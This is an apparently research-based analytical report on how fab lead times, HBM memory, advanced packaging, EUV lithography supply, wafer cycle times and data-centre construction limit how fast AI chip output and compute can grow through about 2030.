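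Some recent projects seem to be faster than Wei's rule. Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that in October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with production to start in the first half of 2028, only 15 to 20 months later. In April TSMC had described another Tainan fab that would begin production within about a year. But TSMC may have decided to build these fabs and begun preparing well before it announced them, and both are at a site where it already has staff, suppliers and utilities, so neither case shows that it can now build a fab from scratch that quickly.

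TSMC can also get more out of its existing fabs. It is converting 5-nanometre production lines to 3-nanometre ones, which can reuse 85–90% of the machines. This helps customers who need the newer chips but takes capacity from those who use the older ones. In January Wei estimated that AI had improved productivity in TSMC's own fabs by 1% or 2%. TSMC is also closing two old fabs that process smaller wafers, to free space for advanced production.

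All this has contributed less to the growth of AI chips than the shift of capacity from other products. TSMC expects to ship 11 times as many wafers for AI processors in 2026 as in 2022, a rise of about 1.8× a year. Over roughly the same period, it has been increasing its combined 3- and 5-nanometre capacity by 25% a year, or 2.4× in four years. The remaining factor of about 4.5 comes from AI's rising share of capacity. This split is rough, because some AI chips in 2022 came from older production lines. Once AI has taken most of the capacity, the supply of AI chips will grow more slowly unless total wafer output grows much faster.

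Demand has risen faster than TSMC planned for. By the end of March 2026, the company needed 1.5 times as many machines for the year as it had estimated in late 2025, and by July it needed 1.9 times as many, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*. Its capex budget rose by only about 15% over the same period. Some of the extra machines may be cheaper types, and TSMC may pay for others in later years.

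Toolmakers have struggled to keep up. In June Wei said TSMC was short of machines for making advanced chips, and that toolmakers blamed a shortage of components (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). A month later TSMC's finance chief said he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans. Both statements can be true if those plans already account for how many machines toolmakers can deliver. In October TSMC still described the supply of machines as tight, and expected the chip shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026.

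The shortage may be somewhat smaller than customers' requests imply. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's forecast individually, but that when "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth". Several companies may each plan to win the same share of the market, and they cannot all succeed. TSMC therefore builds less than its customers request in total.

### How a lead time affects growth

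A long lead time does not by itself make capacity grow slowly. Let *O(t)* be the fab capacity that companies order in year *t*, and suppose orders grow by a steady factor *g* each year. If every fab takes *L* years to build, the capacity that opens in year *t* is

$$C(t) = O(t-L) = g^{-L}\,O(t)$$

The amount opening is smaller than the amount on order, but both grow by the same factor each year. If chipmakers foresee the growth, they can avoid a shortage by ordering today what customers will need in *L* years.

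Unexpected growth in orders is different. In the made-up example below, orders grow 20% a year until year 0 and then double every year, and the lead time is three years.

| Year | Capacity ordered | Capacity opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 58 |
| 1 | 200 | 69 |
| 2 | 400 | 83 |
| 3 | 800 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 400 |

The capacity opening each year keeps growing at the old rate of 20% for three years, then doubles in year 4. The ratio of orders to openings rises from 1.7 to 8 by year 3, then stays there. Real fabs would respond more gradually, since each still has to ramp up after it opens.

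TSMC's sudden need for more machines in 2026 should follow a similar pattern. Most of the new fabs will add little output in 2027, which fits the forecast of a worse shortage that year. Wafer output should grow faster in 2028 and 2029. That acceleration could happen even without a takeoff, because companies have already ordered the capacity.

A takeoff that surprised chipmakers would affect wafer supply much less at first. If AI began to speed up its own development at the start of 2029, and chipmakers immediately ordered many more fabs, Wei's rule suggests the new fabs would open in 2031 or 2032 and reach full output between 2032 and 2034. If the takeoff lasted only a year or two, nearly all the wafers made during it would come from fabs that companies had chosen to build before it began.

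Chipmakers could shorten this delay by putting up buildings in advance and leaving them empty. Four buildings, at $4–6 billion each, would cost about a tenth of the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that adding new machines to an existing fab takes about two years, compared with four to five years to build a new one. Empty buildings might save a similar amount of time, but only if toolmakers could supply the machines when demand rose.

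### Do lead times grow with scale?

The argument above assumes a constant lead time. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that lead times increase as AI developers invest more, because larger investments are held up by slower parts of the supply chain.

| A developer's investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
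| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

From these estimates, Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. It estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that this was growing about 2.2× a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035, which would mean average growth of about 1.55× a year.

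A rising lead time slows growth, but the table alone does not explain a five-year delay. At 2.2× a year, orders take 2.9 years to grow tenfold. If the lead time rises by one year with each tenfold increase in orders, deliveries take 3.9 years to grow tenfold, which is 1.8× a year. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold increases, so deliveries would reach $1 trillion 1.8 years late, in about 2032.

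The delays must add up from one step to the next to reach 2035. Epoch AI argues that they will, because investors will not risk a thousandfold expansion all at once. They will pay for a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Suppose three successive steps have lead times of two, three and four years. A company that waits for each step to finish before starting the next will complete the third after nine years. If it starts one step each year, the building periods overlap and it will complete the third after six. Epoch AI's five-year delay amounts to about 2.7 years for each tenfold step, close to a full lead time for projects of this size.

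So the forecast depends heavily on investors waiting. Epoch AI acknowledges that better benchmarks might let investors judge the returns sooner, and that lead times might grow more slowly with scale than it estimated. So far investors have waited less than the argument requires. Anthropic's lenders committed nearly $50 billion before its revenue jumped, and TSMC has raised its spending years before it will know what the new fabs earn. But TSMC has done some waiting. Wei questioned his customers for months before settling the 2026 budget, and the company has left the timetable for its latest Arizona investment open.

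Tying fab lead times to the size of one developer's investment has another problem. TSMC builds for all its customers together and starts years ahead, so the fabs a developer needs may already be running when its investment reaches $300 billion. It is also unclear why lead times should keep rising beyond that level. If companies can find enough workers and machines, they can build ten fabs in the same time as one.

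The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. According to Epoch AI's later figures, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 3× a year, faster than the 2.2× trend, and worldwide additions of compute had shown no clear slowdown since 2024. If the value of OpenAI's compute also grew 3× a year from $15 billion in mid-2025, it would pass $1 trillion in 2029.

This is evidence against the early part of the forecast, but it hardly tests the part about fabs. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. Even if it grew 3× a year, OpenAI would not reach $300 billion, the level at which Epoch AI expects new fabs to become the main constraint, until early 2028. A delay until 2035 looks too long if investors continue to order before they see returns. A shorter delay remains plausible, especially if the toolmakers and their suppliers have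 to build new factories before they can equip many more fabs.

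## Lithography machines, memory and packaging

New fabs will only produce more AI chips if memory, packaging and lithography machines keep pace. Each finished chip needs a processor, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a slot on an advanced packaging line, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. If the industry has enough processor wafers for $N_w$ chips, enough memory for $N_m$ and enough packaging for $N_p$, the number it can finish is

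$$N = \min(N_w, N_m, N_p)$$

If the industry has enough processors for 10 million chips, enough memory for 6 million and enough packaging for 5 million, it can finish only 5 million. Doubling the supply of processors would not raise output, and doubling packaging would raise it only to 6 million, because memory would then run short.

The scarcest input has changed several times in recent years. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, names packaging, electricity and data centres as the earlier limits in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview. He argues that companies could expand all of these fairly quickly, and that as they do, the limit moves to whatever takes longest to expand. He expects that to be fab space in 2026 and 2027, and EUV machines by 2028 or 2029.

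### What limited production in 2025

Epoch AI estimated in March 2026 that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's form of advanced packaging, in 2025, and over 90% of HBM by value. But it estimated that they used only about 12% of advanced processor wafers, meaning those of the 3- to 5-nanometre generations.

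Epoch AI started from its estimates of chip sales and added the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. It converted these into wafers, memory and packaging, using the size of each chip, its yield and the memory it carries. It then estimated the total supply of each input:

- For wafers, it divided TSMC's revenue from each process generation by an estimated price, then scaled up for TSMC's market share of about 90%. This gave 3.2–3.5 million wafers.
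- For HBM, it used the memory maker Micron's estimates of the market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.
- For packaging, which TSMC does not disclose, it used outside estimates of monthly capacity.

A fab makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before, so Epoch AI shifted each supply period to match.

Many of these inputs are rough, and leaving out the stocks held by Google and Amazon probably makes all the percentages slightly too low. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of several to close the gap between 12% and 90%.

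The packaging result is stronger evidence of a bottleneck than the HBM result. Epoch AI compared packaging use with capacity, so a share above 90% means the lines were nearly full. It compared HBM use with sales, however, and AI chip designers would have bought most of the HBM sold even if memory makers had had spare capacity, because little else uses it. Rising prices are better evidence of a memory shortage.

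Packaging capacity can grow quickly. According to the figures Epoch AI used, it rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. It grew about 2.6× in 2024 and 1.9× in 2025, much faster than advanced wafer capacity. But both packaging and advanced wafers were still in short supply in July 2026 (Chen 2026, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*).

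### Taking wafers from phones and computers

If AI processors used 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, the other 88% went into phones, computers and other equipment. Had all of those wafers gone to AI instead, it would have had about eight times as many (1 ÷ 0.12) without any new fabs. But they would have produced few extra AI chips in 2025, because packaging lines were full. Packaging capacity has recently doubled about once a year, and at that rate it would take about three years to grow eightfold.

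This reserve is already shrinking. If TSMC's AI wafer shipments kept growing 1.8× a year and its combined 3- and 5-nanometre capacity 1.25×, AI's share of that capacity would grow 1.44× a year, passing 50% in 2029 and reaching 100% in 2031. If a takeoff began in 2029, switching the remaining capacity to AI could then at most double AI's wafer supply.

The reserve is also smaller in the newest generations. A chip design is tied to one manufacturing process, and Nvidia's Rubin chips mostly use 3-nanometre wafers. Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin systems, measured as the industry often does by the electricity they draw, takes about 55,000 of these wafers. TSMC could make 160,000–175,000 of them a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Commercial Times report cited in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026). That is enough for 35–38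 gigawatts a year. Patel estimates that 20–30 gigawatts of AI chips are currently added each year. If all of them used 3-nanometre wafers in the same proportion as Rubin, they would already take more than half of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity, and annual additions could grow by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9 before using all of it.

Apple has been the largest user of 3-nanometre wafers and is now moving to 2 nanometres, which frees some 3-nanometre capacity. However, AI companies cannot get this capacity just by outbidding others. Nvidia secured its large share by placing non-cancellable orders earlier than Google or Amazon did. Patel infers from supply-chain data that when Google later asked for more, TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026. He also reports that TSMC prefers to give capacity to makers of ordinary server processors because it expects their demand to be steadier.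 A takeoff might change TSMC's preferences, but existing contracts would still delay the shift of capacity to AI chips.

Patel goes further and argues that no more capacity can be moved from phones and computers to AI, because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's 12%, or with his own forecast that phone sales will fall by about half. His claim is more plausible for 3-nanometre wafers and memory than for advanced chips as a whole.

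### The memory shortage

Memory makers produce HBM from DRAM, the same kind of memory that phones and computers use. But a wafer of HBM holds only a third to a quarter as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so memory makers have to withhold three or four gigabytes from other products to supply one extra gigabyte to an AI chip.

Total memory supply has grown slowly because memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. They started again only after prices had risen, so Patel expects no meaningful new fab space until late 2027 or 2028. Meanwhile, they are increasing output at existing sites, and Micron has bought an older chip factory in Taiwan. Memory makers told ASML they were sold out for 2026, according to Newsquawk's *ASML CEO says AI investments translate into a "lot of demand"*.

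By March 2026 the price of DRAM had roughly tripled, from $3–4 a gigabyte to about $12. That raises the cost of 12 gigabytes of memory in a phone from around $50 to around $150. Patel also estimated that memory would take about 30% of the large technology companies' capital spending in 2026.

He forecast that phone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. He expected cheap and mid-range phones to account for most of the fall, because memory makes up more of their cost and their makers have thinner margins to absorb higher memory prices. SemiAnalysis's analysts in Asia already saw Xiaomi and Oppo halving their output of these phones. Cheap phones contain little memory, so making fewer of them frees less memory for AI than the drop in phone sales suggests.

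Patel estimates that consumer devices still accounted for more than half of memory demand in March 2026, so AI companies could take a larger share. But Rubin systems use about three wafers of memory for every wafer of 3-nanometre chips, so a memory shortage could stop AI companies from using many of the chip wafers they might take from phones.

AI chips could in principle use ordinary DRAM, which would give three or four times as many bits per wafer as HBM, but it transfers data much more slowly. One stack of the latest HBM has 2,048 data connections, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, or roughly 2.5 terabytes a second in total. Ordinary DRAM has room for 64 to 128 connections along the same length of chip edge and delivers 64–128 gigabytes a second, which is 20 to 40 times slower, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

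Patel adds that customers show little interest in slower AI, even at a much lower price. He thinks Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus model by a factor of four or five if it halved the speed, using the HBM chips it already has. This is decent evidence about today's paying users, but weaker evidence about a developer running many automated researchers at once, which might accept slower answers to get more of them.

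### What an EUV machine contains

Makers of advanced processors and makers of memory both need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. A lithography machine shines light through an optical system to print the pattern of one chip layer onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. A stencil called a mask, or reticle, holds the pattern. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, about 20 of which use EUV.

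Patel divides the machine into four main parts:

- The light source comes from Cymer, a company in San Diego that ASML owns. It releases tiny droplets of tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two hits shape the droplet, and the third makes it give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.
- The optics come mainly from the German firm Carl Zeiss. Each machine has about 18 mirrors with many extremely thin coatings, and small errors in a coating or in the curve of a mirror spoil the image.
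- The reticle stage, made in Wilton, Connecticut, moves the mask.
- The wafer stage, made in Europe, moves the wafer in the opposite direction. Both stages accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity, yet successive layers have to line up to within about 3 nanometres.

ASML assembles and tests the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, and flies it to the customer in many planes. Putting it back together and testing it again takes many months.

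Production is small and specialised. Building 65 machines a year, with 18 mirrors each, takes about 1,200 mirrors. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on the mirrors, and that firms cannot train replacements quickly. More than 10,000 suppliers contribute to the machines, directly or through other suppliers.

Money is a much smaller obstacle. An EUV machine costs $300–400 million. The machines needed to produce a gigawatt of AI chips each year cost about $1.2 billion, while each gigawatt of finished data-centre capacity costs about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices and one year's chips bore the full increase, the cost of a gigawatt would rise by less than 3%. The actual rise would be far smaller because the machines work for a decade or more. But ASML has not raised prices faster than its machines have improved. Patel suggests that an investor could offer ASML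 a billion dollars for the right to buy ten machines two years later, which would at least signal future demand, but he doubts that ASML would agree.

### ASML's production plans

ASML has raised its production plans repeatedly during 2026. In April it expected to deliver at least 60 standard EUV machines that year and to have capacity for at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In July ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and about 110 in 2028. These figures exclude its newer "High NA" machines, which print finer patterns.

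Customers had booked nearly all of ASML's EUV capacity through 2027, according to a July report published by Euronext. The plans include machines for Musk's Terafab. In September, JPMorgan analysts who had met ASML's finance chief wrote that the company was looking for ways to make more than 110 EUV machines in 2028 (Insider Monkey, *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*).

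By October even the expanded plan was too small. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers" (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). ASML had begun building a second large campus in Eindhoven the month before. Some customers now want to discuss orders for 2029 and 2030. But Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that this interest may not lead to sales, and forecasts can change before ASML delivers the machines.

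ASML's response within a single year has been small. TSMC's forecast of its equipment needs for 2026 nearly doubled, but ASML raised its plan for the year by only 8%, from at least 60 EUV machines in April to about 65 in July. The two figures are not directly comparable, because TSMC's covers every kind of equipment and ASML's covers every customer. Some of TSMC's extra demand could also be precautionary. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) warns that companies may order too much during a shortage and leave toolmakers with a glut if demand slows.

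### The 200-gigawatt ceiling

Dylan Patel uses the number of EUV machines to estimate how many AI chips the world could make in 2030. He measures output in gigawatts of Rubin systems, counting the electricity that the servers draw but not cooling or other losses.

A gigawatt needs 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips. With 20 EUV exposures each, that makes 1.1 million exposures. It also needs about 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre chips and 170,000 wafers of memory, which bring the total to about 2 million. One machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it makes

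$$75 \times 24 \times 365 \times 0.9 \approx 590{,}000 \text{ exposures}$$

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5. He estimates that chipmakers had 250–300 machines in early 2026, and assumes that ASML would add about 70 that year, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to roughly 700 by the end of the decade. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that is enough to make 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year.

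OpenAI's Sam Altman wants 52 gigawatts a year by 2030, and Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space before then. Those two plans alone would use three-quarters of the total.

Growth from 20–30 gigawatts in 2026 to 200 in 2030 is 1.6× to 1.8× a year. Additions of computing power have recently grown about 2.5× a year. For that rate to continue up to the 200-gigawatt ceiling, chips' computing power per watt would have to grow 1.4× to 1.55× a year. If additions grew 4× a year, computing power per watt would have to grow 2.2× to 2.5×.

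Patel assumes that AI gets every EUV machine, which he acknowledges is unrealistic. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, today's 20–30 gigawatts use about 70 to 105 machines, or roughly a third of those in use. The eightfold increase from 25 to 200 gigawatts combines a factor of about 2.5 from having more machines with a factor of about 3.1 from taking them away from other products. If AI got only half of the machines in 2030, the ceiling would be 100 gigawatts and growth from 25 would average 1.4× a year.

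Chipmakers would also need more fabs. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts would take 11 million wafers a year, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of all advanced wafers for 2025. To reach that, output would have to grow about 27% a year for five years, slightly faster than TSMC has expanded recently, and nearly all of the wafers would have to go to AI.

### How far the ceiling could move

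ASML's latest plans raise this limit. The table starts from 275 machines at the beginning of 2026, the middle of Patel's range, and uses his figure of 3.5 machines per gigawatt. The lower figures for 2029 and 2030 are based on ASML continuing to make 110 machines a year, and the higher ones on its output continuing to grow 30% a year.

| Year | EUV machines delivered | Machines in place at year end | Gigawatts a year if all served AI |
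|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 97 |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 121 |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 153 |
| 2029 | 110–143 | 645–678 | 184–194 |
| 2030 | 110–186 | 755–864 | 216–247 |

Patel expected ASML to need until the end of the decade to make a little over 100 lithography machines a year. ASML may now reach that rate in 2028, but this would raise the 2030 ceiling on chip output by only about 8–23%. Output depends on all the machines in place, so it rises by a smaller percentage than deliveries do. If ASML made 170 machines in 2028, double its plan for 2027, the number in place would grow by 40% that year instead of 26%. Machines delivered late in 2030 would also add almost nothing to that year's output.

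Lithography would still allow a temporary surge. If every lithography machine were making AI chips by the end of 2028, the AI chip capacity added each year could rise from about 25 to 153 gigawatts, growing 2.5× a year, not counting improvements in the chips. After that, annual additions would grow only as fast as the number of machines, around 20–27% a year. But shortages of memory and 3-nanometre wafers would probably prevent such a fast switch to AI chips.

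Faster machines could help more. ASML specifies 260 wafers an hour for its forthcoming NXE:3800F, and a more powerful light source should allow about 330 by 2031, according to MarketBeat. Patel's average of 75 is much lower, probably because the installed machines include older models and real production layers often need longer exposures than the specification is based on. He ignored improvements in speed to keep the calculation simple. If the average machine became 27% faster, the same gain as from 260 to 330, his ceiling would rise to about 254 gigawatts.

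Some of this gain could arrive quickly. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July 2026 that many upgrades for installed machines are largely software, take little machine time and raise output at once. Sales from upgrades and servicing reached €3.29 billion in the third quarter, up from €2.76 billion in the second. In a sudden takeoff, chipmakers could buy upgrades long before ASML could deliver many more machines. But few upgrades may be left to buy by the time a takeoff begins, because customers are already taking whatever they can get.

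ASML (2026) reports that makers of both memory and advanced processors keep increasing their use of EUV in newer chips, which works against these gains. If a processor wafer needed 25 exposures instead of 20, a gigawatt of chips would take about 2.3 million exposures and Patel's ceiling would fall to about 176 gigawatts. The finer process might still give more computing power per gigawatt, in which case total compute would fall by a smaller percentage than the ceiling.

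Gigawatts are an imperfect measure for the same reason. Patel notes that chipmakers could double the power they put through each square millimetre of silicon and get perhaps 20% more performance. The same wafers would then count as twice as many gigawatts but provide only 1.2 times as much compute.

Chipmakers could also get around the shortage by making AI processors on 7-nanometre lines, which can use older "deep ultraviolet" machines and print the finest layers in several passes. Patel's interviewer suggested that this might add 50 or 100 gigawatts. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about a third as many as the more recent B100. Patel replied that the gap is much larger in practice. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves about ten times more slowly between chips in a rack than within a chip, and another ten times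 more slowly between racks. Spreading the work over more, weaker chips therefore wastes time. Patel says Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times faster than its Hopper chips, though they perform only two or three times as many operations a second.

That comparison is weak evidence against older processes, because Hopper and Blackwell use the same process generation. The difference between them comes from chip design and networking, and Patel accepts that engineers could bring some of those improvements to a new 7-nanometre chip. A stronger objection is that 7-nanometre chips would still need modern memory. Memory and the few 5-nanometre wafers account for about 0.9 million of the 2 million exposures per gigawatt. An extra 100 gigawatts of 7-nanometre chips would therefore occupy nearly 160 EUV machines, and the overall ceiling would rise from 200 to about 255 gigawatts. Patel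 thinks companies might make these chips if they became desperate enough for compute.

New manufacturing technology could make a bigger difference, but probably not until after 2030. Intel began using High NA machines in production in 2026. Several companies are trying to replace the tin-droplet light source with particle accelerators, which are large and complicated. Patel thinks it very unlikely that anything simple and easy to scale will replace EUV by 2030. ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s but took another five to seven years to get it into mass production. Patel considers stacked "3D DRAM" much more likely. It would store many more bits per EUV exposure, which would free machines to make processors. But memory makers plan to introduce it at the end of the decade or early in the next, and they would have to refit their fabs to make it.

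## From silicon wafer to running data centre

Even a fully equipped fab takes months to turn a blank wafer into finished chips. Epoch AI allows 16 weeks between fabrication and shipment, with packaging about halfway through, but the wait from a blank wafer can be longer. The Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted by EmbeddedRelated, gives 14–20 weeks in the fab for advanced wafers and up to six more for packaging and testing. So if AI companies suddenly bought wafers that phone makers would have used, the extra chips would begin to ship about four to six months later.

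### Why a wafer takes months

A fab builds a chip one layer at a time. For each layer, machines clean the wafer, deposit a thin film, print the pattern by lithography, etch away unwanted material and inspect the result. An advanced wafer may go through lithography 80 times or more, according to IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture*. Fabs typically need 1 to 1.5 days per layer, and the best need 0.8, Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. At the typical speed, 80 layers take 80–120 days, or 11–17 weeks.

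Wafers spend most of that time waiting. They usually travel in lots of 25, and none can move on until a machine has finished the whole lot. In *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning*, Tassel, Kovács and colleagues (2023) studied a simulated fab with more than 1,000 machines. An ordinary lot there needs about 17 days of processing but takes 52–73 days to get through, so it spends two-thirds to three-quarters of its time waiting.

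Queues form because machines are expensive and fabs keep them busy. In the simplest model, with one machine and lots that arrive at random, the average time a lot spends at a step is

$$T = \frac{p}{1-u}$$

where *p* is the processing time and *u* is the share of time the machine is in use. A one-hour step takes 2 hours if the machine is busy half the time, 10 hours at 90% and 20 hours at 95%. Real fabs do better than this, partly because several machines can share a queue, but their queues also grow steeply as they fill up.

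A fab could get each wafer through faster by starting fewer of them, since they would spend less time queuing for machines, but it would then finish fewer each month. Once a fab is full, its busiest machines limit its output, so shorter queues alone do not produce more chips. Shorter queues do help when customers want a different product, such as a new design or AI processors instead of phone chips.

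Better scheduling can shorten the queues without leaving machines idle. Tassel and colleagues trained a neural network to choose which lots the machines should take next. It cut an ordinary lot's time by 26% in one version of a simulated fab and by 15.5% in another. They did not test it in a real fab, and thought operators might be reluctant to trust it.

### What rush processing gains

Fabs can also move selected lots to the front of every queue. Under conventional scheduling in the same simulation, these "hot lots" took 24–27 days instead of 52–73. But other lots then wait longer.

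*Putting a Price Tag on Hot Lots and Expediting in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Neuner, Haeussler and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in a simulation of a smaller fab whose bottleneck machines were busy 95% of the time. When one lot in five had priority, the cost of holding these "hot" lots while they were unfinished fell by 64%, which implies that they spent about 64% less time in the fab. The holding cost for the other lots rose by 16%, and the total holding cost hardly changed. When two lots in five had priority, the holding cost for the others rose by 41%.

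Rush processing therefore helps some customers at the expense of others. AI processors and the chips that support them take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. Giving all of them priority would speed them up much less than rushing only a few lots, because most of the lots competing for the same machines would also be AI chips.

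Individual customers will still pay a great deal to go first. In 2024 DIGITIMES reported that Chinese customers were offering TSMC 40% extra for "super hot runs". By January 2026 some customers were willing to pay up to 100% extra, according to a JPMorgan analysis described in Zuhair's *TSMC's Chip Demand Is So Gigantic*. Paying extra makes most sense for test chips, since a design team needs only a few wafers and may be unable to continue without them. Even the fastest service takes about two months, according to a contributor to *Durations of process steps?*, an industry forum discussion.

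### From shipment to use

Once the chips arrive, workers have to install the servers, connect them to power, cooling and the network, and find the faulty parts. Patel says some cloud companies take six months to do this and others much less. Workers have to remove about 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips after installation, though some only need plugging back in.

When supply is growing fast, even a short delay leaves much of the world's compute idle. If the stock grows by a factor *g* each year and installation takes *d* years, the share of delivered compute that is not yet running is

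$$1 - g^{-d}$$

If delivered compute grows 2.5× a year, a six-month delay would leave 37% of it idle, and a two-month delay 14%. Cutting the delay from six months to two would therefore give a one-time 36% increase in running compute. Six months is the slow end of Patel's range, so the actual gain is probably smaller.

### How fast a better design spreads

A better chip design affects the total stock of compute gradually, because older chips remain in use. Suppose additions have grown 2.5× a year for a long time, so that chips made in the last twelve months are about 60% of the stock. If chipmakers then switch all production to a design twice as powerful as the chips they would otherwise have made, the stock of compute after a year will be about 1.6 times what it would have been without the switch.

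Let the stock at the moment of the switch be 1. Without the new design, it would reach $g^t$ after *t* years, an increase of $g^t - 1$. The new design doubles that increase, so it raises the stock by

$$\frac{1 + 2(g^t - 1)}{g^t} - 1 = 1 - g^{-t}$$

This comes to about 37% after six months of output and 60% after a year. A real switch would take longer; Blackwell chips, for example, took about a year to become dominant. The last column of the table assumes the new design's share of production rises steadily from 0% to 100% over a year.

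| Time since first volume shipments | Gain if all production switches at once | Gain if the switch takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 3% |
| 6 months | 37% | 10% |
| 1 year | 60% | 35% |
| 2 years | 84% | 74% |

Both columns assume smooth growth, no retirements and immediate installation. They also assume that the new chip is no harder to make and that memory and packaging keep pace. Faster growth would spread the design sooner. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) puts average growth since 2022 at 3.3× a year. At that rate, an immediate switch would make the stock 45% larger after six months, and 70% larger after a year, than it would be without the switch.

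The table also leaves out the time before the first volume shipments. Designing a leading chip takes a year or more, although design teams are under pressure to cut testing and validation "from years to months", according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026). Making the first test chips then takes two to six months, depending on how much the company pays to rush them, and the first volume production run takes another four to six. The first large shipments would therefore come at least 18 months after design work began, and faults in the test chips would delay them further.

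Even if AI could finish a design in a day, the test and production runs would still take 6–12 months. With a gradual switch to the new design, the stock would be about a third larger one year later. A company could save some months by starting volume production before it had tested the first chips, but a serious fault might then force it to scrap thousands of wafers.

### Data-centre building times

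Companies typically need one to two years to build a large data centre, and Epoch AI (2025) found that even gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less. But in 2024 xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre, with 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days.

xAI saved much of the usual time by moving into an idle appliance factory in Memphis. Because the factory already had walls and a roof, the 122 days are best compared with the later stages of an ordinary project. Epoch AI assumes that these take 150 days by default, from a finished roof to first operation. On that comparison, xAI did the same work only about four weeks faster than usual.

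The site also had water, a grid connection and a nearby gas pipeline. xAI used the gas to generate electricity on site, which avoided a long wait for a larger grid connection. Patel says this approach has since spread widely, though xAI ran into regulatory problems in Memphis and had to build a power plant across the state border. Other companies can copy on-site generation more easily than they can find empty factories in suitable places.

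xAI's next site was also quick. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had no computing power at the end of February 2025 and about 280,000 H100-equivalents by mid-October, less than eight months later.

Since August 2024, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months (3.3× a year) and the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months (2.3× a year), according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. These rates imply that computing power per watt at the largest sites has improved by about 1.4× a year.

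In November 2026 the largest AI data centre site by electrical capacity was Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI infers many of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

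The largest site on Epoch AI's list of current projects is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That would be a doubling in about 16 months instead of ten. But the list includes only sites where construction has started, so a company that breaks ground in early 2027 might still finish a larger site by the end of 2028.

### What sets the pace

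Arranging a data centre's electricity often takes longer than constructing the building. A large grid connection can require new power lines, transformers and permits, and a long wait behind other projects. Patel expects about half of the data-centre capacity added towards the end of the decade to have its own power supply, even though this usually costs more than grid power.

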